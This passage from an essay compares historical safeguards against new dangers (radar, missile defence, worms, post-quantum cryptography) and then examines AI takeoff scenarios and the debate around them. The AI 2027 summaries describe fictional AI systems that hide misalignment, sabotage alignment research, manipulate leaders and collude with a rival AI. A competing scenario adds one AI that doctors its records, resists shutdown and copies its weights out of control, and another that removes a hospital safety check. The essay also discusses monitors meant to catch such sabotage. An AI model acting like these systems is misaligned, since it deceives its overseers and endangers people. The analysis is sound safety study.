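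But bombers became faster. In 1918 fighters could take off when raiders crossed the coast and still hope to catch them. By the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast, so fighters had to take off while the enemy was still out at sea. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's home defences, describes attempts to get earlier warning, including a 200-foot concrete "acoustic mirror" that worked poorly. In a speech on disarmament in November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reprints the speech.

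Alexander thinks Baldwin exaggerated. In the 1931 exercises, fighters intercepted 83 percent of the daylight raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids, so it would have been more accurate to say that some bombers would always get through. But Penley's *Early Radar History* describes a 1934 exercise in which well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance. Faster bombers may explain part of the difference. In 1933 the head of Britain's air defences asked for a review because ground observers could no longer give enough warning.

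Diplomats at Geneva tried to ban bombers and failed. Nobody could define them in a way that would stop an aggressor from dropping bombs from other aircraft, and airliners could be put to military use.

In January 1935 an Air Ministry official asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt said they could not, but might locate one. On 26 February he used an existing radio station and an improvised receiver to detect a bomber on three runs out of four, at distances of up to eight miles. By July his team could detect aircraft at 25 miles.

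Building the stations was much slower. The government approved the first five in 1935 and expected them within six months, but by the summer of 1937 only one worked properly. The Air Ministry then calculated that if it waited for all five before starting on the other 15, the chain would not be ready before the spring of 1940, so it ordered the whole chain at once. Some 18 stations were working when war began in September 1939, according to *Ground Radar, Early Warning equipments*. Heavy air attacks on Britain began the following summer, 66 months after Watson-Watt's discovery.

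Britain's first radar demonstration took a few weeks to arrange, and installing the chain of stations took about four and a half years. If the discovery had come three years later, the chain would have been finished in 1942 on the same timetable. Installation went this fast only because the RAF already had fighters, observers, control rooms and telephone lines that could use the new information.

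Radar also let defenders wait until the attacker had chosen a target before committing their forces. In 1936 inspectors began touring some 200 factories, docks and other "vital points" that might need local protection. Spreading guns and balloons across all of them would have left each one weakly defended. With early warning, the same fighters could meet a raid wherever it came from.

Germany adapted again by bombing at night. British researchers had given priority to long-range warning, and equipment for night fighting came late. On the night of 14 November 1940, about 450 bombers attacked Coventry and killed some 554 people. British fighters flew 125 sorties and shot down none of the bombers. The defenders even tried a drifting minefield of some 900 balloons, about a third of which were defective. Better radar began to arrive around the end of the year, and night fighters detected bombers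 with airborne radar 44 times in January 1941 and 95 times in March. Germany then moved much of its bomber force east to attack the Soviet Union. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, another chapter of Collier's history, describes the night campaign as at best "a drawn battle".

Even so, darkness made the bombers less effective. On 8 May 1941, crews sent to Derby bombed Nottingham by mistake, and crews sent to Nottingham dropped their bombs in open country. The fighters could not stop these night raids, but they reduced the damage by forcing the bombers to fly in the dark.

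Radar explains only part of the difference between the feared and actual deaths, because the danger was also smaller than forecast. The South African Military History Society compares the Ministry of Health's forecast of 600,000 deaths in the first six months of a war with the just under 20,000 people killed in London during the eight months of the Blitz. *The Opening Phase*, also from Collier's history, records that in 1939 the British Air Staff thought Germany had 1,650 long-range bombers when it had 1,180, and that Germany had no plan for the "knock-out blow" that the British were preparing to meet. But the exaggerated fear was useful because it made voters and ministers willing to pay for air defence.

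### Nuclear missiles

Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London in September 1944. They arrived faster than sound, nothing could intercept them, and they killed about 2,700 people in Britain before Allied armies cut off the launch areas. By the end of the 1950s, the Soviet Union and the United States had missiles that could carry nuclear warheads between continents.

The United States has looked for a defence ever since. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost at about $400 billion over more than 65 years and finds that no system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental missiles. It considers only North Korean attacks, of one missile or a salvo of ten, and expects American defences to remain weak even against those for the next 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM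 threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition.

A missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for three to five minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space for most of the flight before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Defenders have the most time during the coasting phase. But there is no air in space to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can use balloons as cheap decoys.

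Hitting the missile while its engines burn avoids that problem but requires an interceptor close by. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only a few are in range at any moment. Responsible Statecraft (2022) quotes the physicists' estimate that it would take many hundreds of orbiting interceptors to defend against one North Korean missile, and thousands to defend against five launched close together. An attacker could therefore force the defender to make that expansion by building only four more missiles.

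In May 2025 President Trump announced a missile shield called Golden Dome. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* gives the price as $175 billion, with completion promised before the end of his term. A year later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the shield could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that senators still doubted in October 2026 that it would work. Supporters of missile defence often point to Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* replies that success against simple rockets is no evidence about intercontinental missiles.

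Defending against conventional bombers and defending against nuclear missiles also require very different success rates. If fighters destroy 10 percent of a bomber force on every raid, and the attacker doesn't replace its losses, about a third of the force is left after ten raids. Such a defence can win a campaign even though nine out of ten bombers survive each raid. A single nuclear warhead could kill a million people, so a defence against nuclear missiles has to be almost perfect from the first attack.

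The United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence rather than defence. Each kept enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the other in return. A missile defence on one side would encourage the other to build more missiles, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both countries' defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002. The American Physical Society lists weapons that Russia and China might use to get around a missile defence, including gliding warheads, nuclear-armed underwater drones and missiles launched from ships just off the American coast. It adds that a missile defence provokes rivals immediately but doesn't protect people decisively until it is nearly perfect.

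Nuclear deterrence counts as a protective tool because it prevents harm, and it arrived soon after the danger. It has worked so far, in the sense that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But it requires an opponent who can be identified and wants to survive, so it would not stop the few people Bostrom worries about who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. It can also fail because of a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

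### Viruses, worms and Kurzweil's verdict

In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper copied itself between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. Users quickly wrote another program, Reaper, to delete it, according to a recollection in Communications of the ACM. The Elk Cloner virus began spreading on Apple computers in 1982, and the first virus for IBM-compatible computers appeared in 1986. Companies were selling antivirus programs by 1987.

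Antivirus programs mostly looked for viruses that somebody had already found. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that a perfect detector is impossible. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if labeled harmless and do nothing if labeled a virus.

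On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads across a network without anyone having to open a file. It exploited flaws in common software and guessed weak passwords to infect perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. It often reinfected the same machine until the machine became too slow to use. Within about a day, programmers at several universities had worked out how to stop it. The same month, the Pentagon's research agency set up a permanent response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the model for others around the world.

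One of the worm's tricks was to send a program more data than it had reserved room for, so that the excess overwrote other parts of memory and took control. Everybody in the field knew about this kind of flaw after 1988, but Code Red and Slammer used it again more than a decade later. For several of the worst later worms, Microsoft had also released a patch for the particular flaw before the attack:

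| Worm | Patch available | Worm released | Days to install the patch | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 | About 359,000 computers infected in one day |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | About 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | Over 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals |
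| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |

The patches were available in time, but many computer owners had not installed them. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers, using passwords it stole from the computers it had already infected.

Ray Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case for nanotechnology. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, he said that defences against them "have kept pace with the dangers". He spoke more modestly of "relative success" in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. According to the profile *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), he still thought the security industry should be a model for fighting pandemics.

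He was right that viruses did not shut down the internet. But he was wrong if "kept pace" means that protection was in place before the harm, as the table shows. Slammer infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a defence invented after its release would have come far too late. Users can restore files from a backup after such a failure, but nobody can undo deaths from a lethal pathogen.

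The internet has also survived partly because criminals who steal card numbers or demand ransoms need a working network, and so do spies. Kurzweil's example therefore shows how defences performed against attackers who mostly did not want to destroy the internet.

### Replacing codes before anyone can break them

Cryptographers had unusually early warning of the threat from quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and related methods, which protect most communication on the internet. No such computer existed, and engineers did not know whether they could build one.

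In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide to propose methods that could replace existing ones and resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It accepted 69 proposals for the first round, and researchers then spent years trying to break them. In 2022 they broke two that had survived several rounds, including SIKE, which took about an hour on a single processor core. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024, when nobody had publicly shown a machine that could break the old methods.

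The protective tool came first, but nobody knows by how much. Estimates of what an attacker needs have also fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, and a colleague calculated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. By 2025, Gidney had reduced the figure to under a million by improving the methods, with no change in the hardware. The new standards could also prove weaker than people think, and people now use AI systems to help look for cryptographic flaws.

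Installing the new encryption is the slow part. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for most of its own switch, and it later estimated the cost to federal agencies at about $7.1 billion. Web traffic switched faster because a few browser makers and server operators could turn on the new encryption with an update. By late 2025 it protected more than half of the human web traffic handled by the network company Cloudflare. Satellites, bank cards and factory controllers take much longer. The replacement of SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, suggests how long. Researchers found a serious weakness in it in 2005, when a better standard already existed, and NIST has given users until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

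For secret messages, the window opens before the dangerous machine exists. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later:

window = date the new encryption is installed − (date the machine exists − years the message must stay secret)

If an organisation installs the new encryption in 2035, the machine arrives in 2040 and messages must stay secret for 25 years, then any messages an eavesdropper recorded during the 20 years from 2015 to 2035 will become readable too soon. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because a forger needs to have the machine when forging them. Replacing them in 2035 would be five years early.

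### The cases side by side

| Case | Danger first real | Safeguard invented | Common | Window | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor control rods | 1942 | 1942 | 1942 | None | None |
| German day bombers | 1939 | 1935 | 1939 | None | None |
| German night bombers | 1940 | 1940 | Spring 1941 | Under a year | Over 40,000 deaths |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1974–75 | 1976 | 4 years | None known |
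| Nuclear weapon locks | Late 1950s | About 1960 | 1960s in Europe | About 5 years; over 30 on US submarines | No known unauthorised use |
| Aircraft steering | 1890s | By 1902 | 1903 | About 10 years | Deaths of a few glider pilots |
| Reactor containment | 1944 | Early 1950s | About 1960 in the US | About 15 years; never closed at Chernobyl | Windscale and Chernobyl releases |
| Airliner collisions | 1922 | 1980s | 1993 in the US | About 70 years | 354 deaths in three US collisions alone |
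| Steam boilers | 1803 | Valve about 1680; national code 1914 | Twentieth century | Over a century | Thousands of deaths |
| Computer worms | 1988 | Often before the worm | Never everywhere | Reopens with each new flaw | Billions of dollars |
| Ballistic missiles | 1944 | No adequate shield | Never | Still open | About 2,700 V-2 deaths in Britain; no nuclear attack |
| Quantum code-breaking | No capable machine known | 2024 | Target of 2035 | Already open for long-lived secrets | None known |

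Safeguards against accidents mostly kept working once they were in place. A defence against an attacker can stop working even if nobody removes it, as London's did when bombers became faster. For the attacker cases, it is therefore more useful to ask how quickly defenders can respond to each change than whether protection "arrived".

Cases like these can disprove a general rule. Radar shows that a defence can be ready for a new weapon, and missiles show that an adequate defence does not always follow. The cases also give rough durations for particular steps, such as four and a half years to install a radar chain under the threat of war. They cannot give the probability that protection will arrive in time for the next danger. Four of the 12 windows closed in less than five years, but that does not make the probability one in three, because the cases are not a random sample.

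People usually choose a case because it supports what they already think. Kurzweil chose computer viruses, and Joy chose Reagan's missile shield. Both examples are real, and either man could have cited the other's. Historians have little to write about when people deal with a danger quietly, so even someone with no view to defend will tend to remember wars and explosions, which makes the record look worse than it was.

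Another kind of selection may make the historical record look better, because nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. Suppose ten inventions each carried the same chance of extinction, either 1 percent or 20 percent, and people did not know which. They would survive all ten with a probability of 90 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. For an outside observer, their survival would be strong evidence of the lower risk, but the survivors could not have observed any other outcome. Bostrom and two colleagues named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing that people may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence and that the historical record is not biased in this way.

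Near misses and smaller disasters avoid most of this problem, because people survive to report them. Petrov's false alarm is better evidence about the safety of deterrence than another peaceful year is. Researchers can also choose a whole class of cases before looking at how they ended. This is hard with weapons, because there are few cases, but much easier with software, because public databases list tens of thousands of flaws a year, often with the dates they were reported, repaired and exploited.

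## Takeoff scenarios and the protection they assume

Forecasters have no past AI takeoffs to study, so they write scenarios, which are stories of how a takeoff might go, often month by month. A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening as written, the chance that all ten do is only 11 percent. But a scenario writer has to decide who builds what and when, which a general argument can leave vague. Readers can then change one of those decisions and see whether the ending still follows.

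### The race ending of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending nearly everyone dies in 2030.

By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. About 300,000 copies run at roughly 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned and hides it, but not perfectly. An older system that monitors it finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. However, such probes also give false alarms, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government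 representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior politicians and military leaders, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. During 2028, both countries' militaries hand more and more work to AI. By the end of that year, AI-managed factories produce a million robots a month. DeepCent's system is also misaligned, and the two systems secretly make a deal. In 2029, both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which humans believe will look after everyone.

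In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors.

People in this story have extraordinary technology before they die. By 2029 they have cures for most diseases, and by 2030 they have nanobots. A graphic also lists cures for cancer and ageing and the uploading of minds to computers. People already had tools that detected the misaligned system in 2027, but the evidence was too ambiguous to settle the argument. In the other ending, the committee has the same evidence and slows down, and humans stay in control. People have a way to get a warning in both endings, which first differ in how people respond to it.

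Kokotajlo and his co-writers compare guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose specific events because vague ones would have taught them less, so the bioweapon illustrates how an AI might win and is not a forecast that it would win that way.

### Powers on one side only

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, mostly leaves aside whether superhuman AI will come that soon or be hostile. He objects that only one side advances in the story, given the technology it describes. He argues that a world that has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 should also have found ways to fend off infections by the middle of 2030. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

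Producing a million new robots a month would be a good answer to the worry that installing air filters takes too long. Somebody would only have to assign the robots to make and fit the filters.

Buterin then estimates what such defences could do. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people immediately that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it threefold. A fairly crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, that makes

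4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer than one. For measles, the usual estimate is 12 to 18 when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin is right that measles could no longer take off, but the upper end leaves no margin. He puts the combined reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and a tenfold reduction would leave measles at 1.2 to 1.8, so outbreaks would still grow.

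Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the measures work independently and reach everyone. If air treatment covers only half of the occasions on which people infect one another, it leaves ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.625 of transmission, which is a 1.6-fold cut instead of a fourfold one. Coverage matters a great deal:

| Coverage | Combined cut | People infected per measles case | Same for a disease that starts at 3 |
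|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures everywhere | 18-fold | 0.67–1.0 | 0.17 |
| Air treatment at half, the others everywhere | 7.2-fold | 1.7–2.5 | 0.42 |
| All three at half | 2.9-fold | 4.2–6.3 | 1.04 |

Early Covid-19 was roughly in the last column, and even patchy defences would nearly have stopped it. An attacker who could design a pathogen would aim for something closer to measles. Patchy defences would still slow its spread. If each case infects 15 others, the sixth round of infection has over 11 million cases. If defences cut transmission 7.2-fold, that round has about 80.

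The threefold factor depends on a test that recognises the pathogen. If tests missed a new, silent pathogen, the total reduction would fall from 18-fold to sixfold. Buterin proposes continually sequencing genetic material from the environment, which can reveal viruses nobody has seen before. His factors are guesses, and only measurement can show how well air cleaning and detection perform.

Buterin doesn't claim that everyone would survive such an attack, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. But deterrence requires someone who can punish the AI for a failed attempt. Consensus-1 has armies of drones, so it could survive a failed plague and try something else. Buterin concedes that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of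 life's molecules). He expects both to be slower and messier than a plague, and easier to defend against.

### Flawless code and loyal advisers

Buterin expects software defenders to win in the end, though many security professionals think they can only patch flaws as they turn up. If everyone has excellent AI for finding bugs, developers can run it before releasing a program and fix whatever it finds. He grants that an attacker with exclusive access to such a tool would find plenty of flaws in the short term. Part of his evidence, a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, comes from a survey compiled by a chatbot and is weak support for such a large claim. His better argument concerns the consistency of AI 2027, which features 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence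 would be much less powerful than the story supposes.

That is a reason to think secure code would be possible in such a world, but the copies work for the attacker. Agent-4 also doesn't have to break in, because OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity, and a disloyal administrator can do a lot of damage even on a system with no bugs.

Buterin proposes countering manipulation with a less centralised flow of information and a personal AI that runs on each user's device and checks what other systems tell the user. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone as an early example. Equipping everybody would take too long, so he would be content to start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the key decisions.

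In AI 2027, Agent-5 manipulates people by subtler means than false messages. It lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice, while playing down arguments against what it wants. Kokotajlo and his co-writers say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. An app that flags false statements would catch little of this. A loyal AI adviser of nearly equal ability might notice what Agent-5 leaves out, but someone would have to build that adviser first.

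Buterin lists three preconditions for his defences. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities that provide physical security. It must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. It must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to work on defence. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, and he disputes the common assumption that the other two cannot be met.

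In AI 2027, all three have failed well before the attack. By 2029 Consensus-1 has no rival, and it has captured the governments and media that might have resisted. Others would need to have filters and vaccines before then, so the important disagreement is about what happens in 2027 and 2028.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a friendly AI company could prepare defences against any particular attack, but doubts that such a company would exist. He sees no contradiction in a scenario that has a cure for cancer but lacks defences, because the misaligned AI systems of OpenBrain and DeepCent do almost all the inventing. Nobody in the scenario ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to align an AI with human-level ability, but by then the leading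 AI could obstruct them with regulation and distractions.

Kokotajlo thinks even a trustworthy rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of aligning a system to delay a careful company by more than three months, in which case the companies still close enough to matter would mostly be the careless ones.

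Another participant, Abram Demski, argued that AI would supply all of Buterin's defensive technology, and that the best AI systems would be allied. If a defence threatened their plans, they could choose not to invent it or supply a version that doesn't work. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any its critics can name. That may be true, but it counts equally against every defence, so it doesn't help decide which ones to build.

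Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, objected to the view that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI. If that is right, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in defences.

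The psychosis example is easy to explain, because people cannot prepare a specific remedy for a harm they don't see coming. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, these effects took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialise. Pandemics are a harder case for Buterin, since millions had just died in one and people still spent little on preventing the next.

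Tom Davidson, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, was more optimistic. He argued that building physical infrastructure takes years, and so does a takeover that depends on it, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. The dates in AI 2027 partly support him. Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A rival six months behind would reach the same level around May 2028, leaving it two years to install defences.

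But Kokotajlo also worried that the defenders would be outthought. In the scenario, the Agent-5 collective does a century of thinking in the first half of 2028. By the time a rival six months behind caught up, Agent-5 would have used that century to look for strategies the defenders had missed, or ways to sabotage their work. A six-month lead therefore matters much less if the defenders already know what to install than if they still have to find out.

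Davidson also doubted that an AI could sabotage defensive research unnoticed. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and developers could train the AI against it.

Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten good ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI might be pursuing none of them. Nobody would take that as proof of bad intent. He argued that a misaligned AI could likewise run plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its system,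 but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

Davidson himself thought it unlikely that OpenBrain would make the effort. His test would also become less useful as the AI grew more capable than the experts, because they can't easily notice that an idea is missing if none of them would have thought of it. Someone also has to act on the result, and in AI 2027 the committee votes to carry on even though it already has evidence of sabotage.

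### How many trustworthy developers remain

If several independent developers remain and at least one has a trustworthy AI, Buterin's defences have a builder. If only one developer remains, or if all the systems are misaligned, they don't. But adding developers also adds chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 20 percent chance of producing an aligned AI:

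| | One developer | Three, succeeding or failing independently | Three, all succeeding or failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI is aligned | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Every AI is aligned | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |

Three independent developers are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everybody, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. In 48 percent of cases, the three developers produce a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. With these numbers, three developers are safer than one if the aligned side wins in more than 40 percent of those mixed cases. The effect of having more developers therefore depends on the offence-defence balance.

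The right-hand column describes what Demski feared. He argued that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might share the same faults. In AI 2027, the United States has a close rival, DeepCent, which is three months behind when Agent-5 appears. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of defending anyone.

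Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to do the same and share the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans, since just one could expose the rest. He argued that humans can make credible offers through courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, answered that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would abandon humans once they were no longer useful. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but he thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large enough share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

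Despite their argument, Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on several points. Both oppose building a single dominant AI and hoping it turns out well, and Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would leave more room to develop and install defences. He also suspects real events would be messier than a clean bioweapon attack. But he would still expect humans to lose if governments and companies already trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

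### A version with three close rivals

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicted that he would get stuck on how the loyal advisers get built and deployed. In Kokotajlo's view, nobody would have the technical ability to do this before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes up part of that challenge. Two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, are now only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down. The scenario keeps the dates of AI 2027, though its writer thinks much of the plot would be similar in 2030 or 2035.

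Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, which slows it down, while its rivals switch to a faster form that humans can't read. Elaris switches only when NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of AI lets it do so without the misbehaviour it saw in earlier experiments. Its system, Elara-3, turns out to be mostly aligned. Meanwhile, a NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, which alarms the public enough for the government to tighten its oversight.

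When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has doctored its own records, so the results are ambiguous, but the President shuts it down. By then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy. It later spreads its parameters across the internet, offers its help to dozens of governments and gains influence over their weapons. It also helps terrorists make viruses. It and its Chinese ally estimate a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. Elara-3 will soon overtake them, so they negotiate. Humans keep the Earth, but the two misaligned systems get three quarters of the rest of the universe.

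Elara-3's greater computing power helps bring about this bargain, and a treaty then keeps the peace. At first, countries enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing and submitting to intense surveillance, at severe economic cost. Special chips that can run only the treaty's own AI take nearly a year to manufacture. According to a note to the scenario, these measures succeed only because people had invested in them before the crisis.

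The scenario barely covers defences against the viruses themselves, the kind Buterin proposed. Its commentary says that misaligned AIs would exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, and that those in the story would eventually have taken over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them. It also warns that close competition gives companies a reason to spend less on safety. In the summer of the story, OpenBrain uses only 3 percent of its computing power for safety, Elaris 7 percent and NeuroMorph 9 percent.

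Having more rivals changes the ending only because one of them has an aligned system. The writer attributes this partly to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

### If AI spreads slowly

In all of these stories, governments and armies hand power to AI within months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that important institutions don't change that fast. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before their effect was clear in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows.

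Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep people from giving AI control over anything important until it has proved reliable on less important tasks.

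They would put most protection outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a criminal, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever or whatever wrote the message. They expect similar defences to help against misaligned AI, and note that defenders can use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before attackers do.

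If most harm comes from widespread use, slow diffusion gives people time to add safeguards, but protective tools have to diffuse too. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic system may take as long to adopt better security, while a criminal can use a new tool the day it appears. Slow diffusion therefore delays the harm that careful institutions might do with AI, but doesn't necessarily delay attacks on them.

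The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Its own scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow diffusion doesn't cover one of the main ways Agent-5 gains power.

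The project also thinks outside defences would fail against a superintelligence. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that attackers are either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or everyone else, and that a good password is enough against everyone else but nothing will stop Mossad. Spy agencies facing such opponents also have to make sure their own staff are loyal, and the project compares alignment to that check. It agrees that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they gain time to find something better. It accepts that defence might be possible if only some AI systems are misaligned, but says there is no defence if both sides' systems are.

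In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no AI should yet control critical systems. They also agree that spreading AI through the economy can help defenders learn to use it. A rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response. It would also keep the new tools from people who might have used them for defence.

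Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would fail if AI as capable as top humans at nearly everything came into use within a decade. They don't expect such AI that soon, because they think it could develop only through slow contact with the real world. The other side expects laboratories to build it by automating AI research. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long today's methods will be adequate, and less about how to protect people from today's AI.

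### The same assumption in laboratory plans

AI companies can't wait for this dispute to end, because their safety plans have to assume some rate of progress. The Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues assumes progress without sudden jumps, which they call "approximate continuity". Two parts of the plan depend on this assumption: developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next, and they need to prepare only for the next few generations, leaving the special risks of superintelligence for later.

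Shah and colleagues say this approach would fail if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, because they would very likely have missed some major problem. Since time may be short, they prefer safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing training methods, even if these are imperfect, over approaches with stronger guarantees that might not be ready in time. They would also have AI do more of the safety work.

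This makes sense for safeguards inside a laboratory. But the plan also includes hardening society, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. Continuity helps less there, because gradual AI progress doesn't by itself speed up a power company's repairs.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out a similar sequence in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view and not a company commitment. He divides the work into preparation, a period in which AI can do much of the research itself, and a final period of broadly superhuman systems. He acknowledges that this structure assumes risk and capability will rise together in a fairly predictable way. Because some precautions take a long time to prepare, the plan also requires developers to have tests for each level of danger ready one level early, and to forecast when each risk will emerge and when its remedy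 can be ready.

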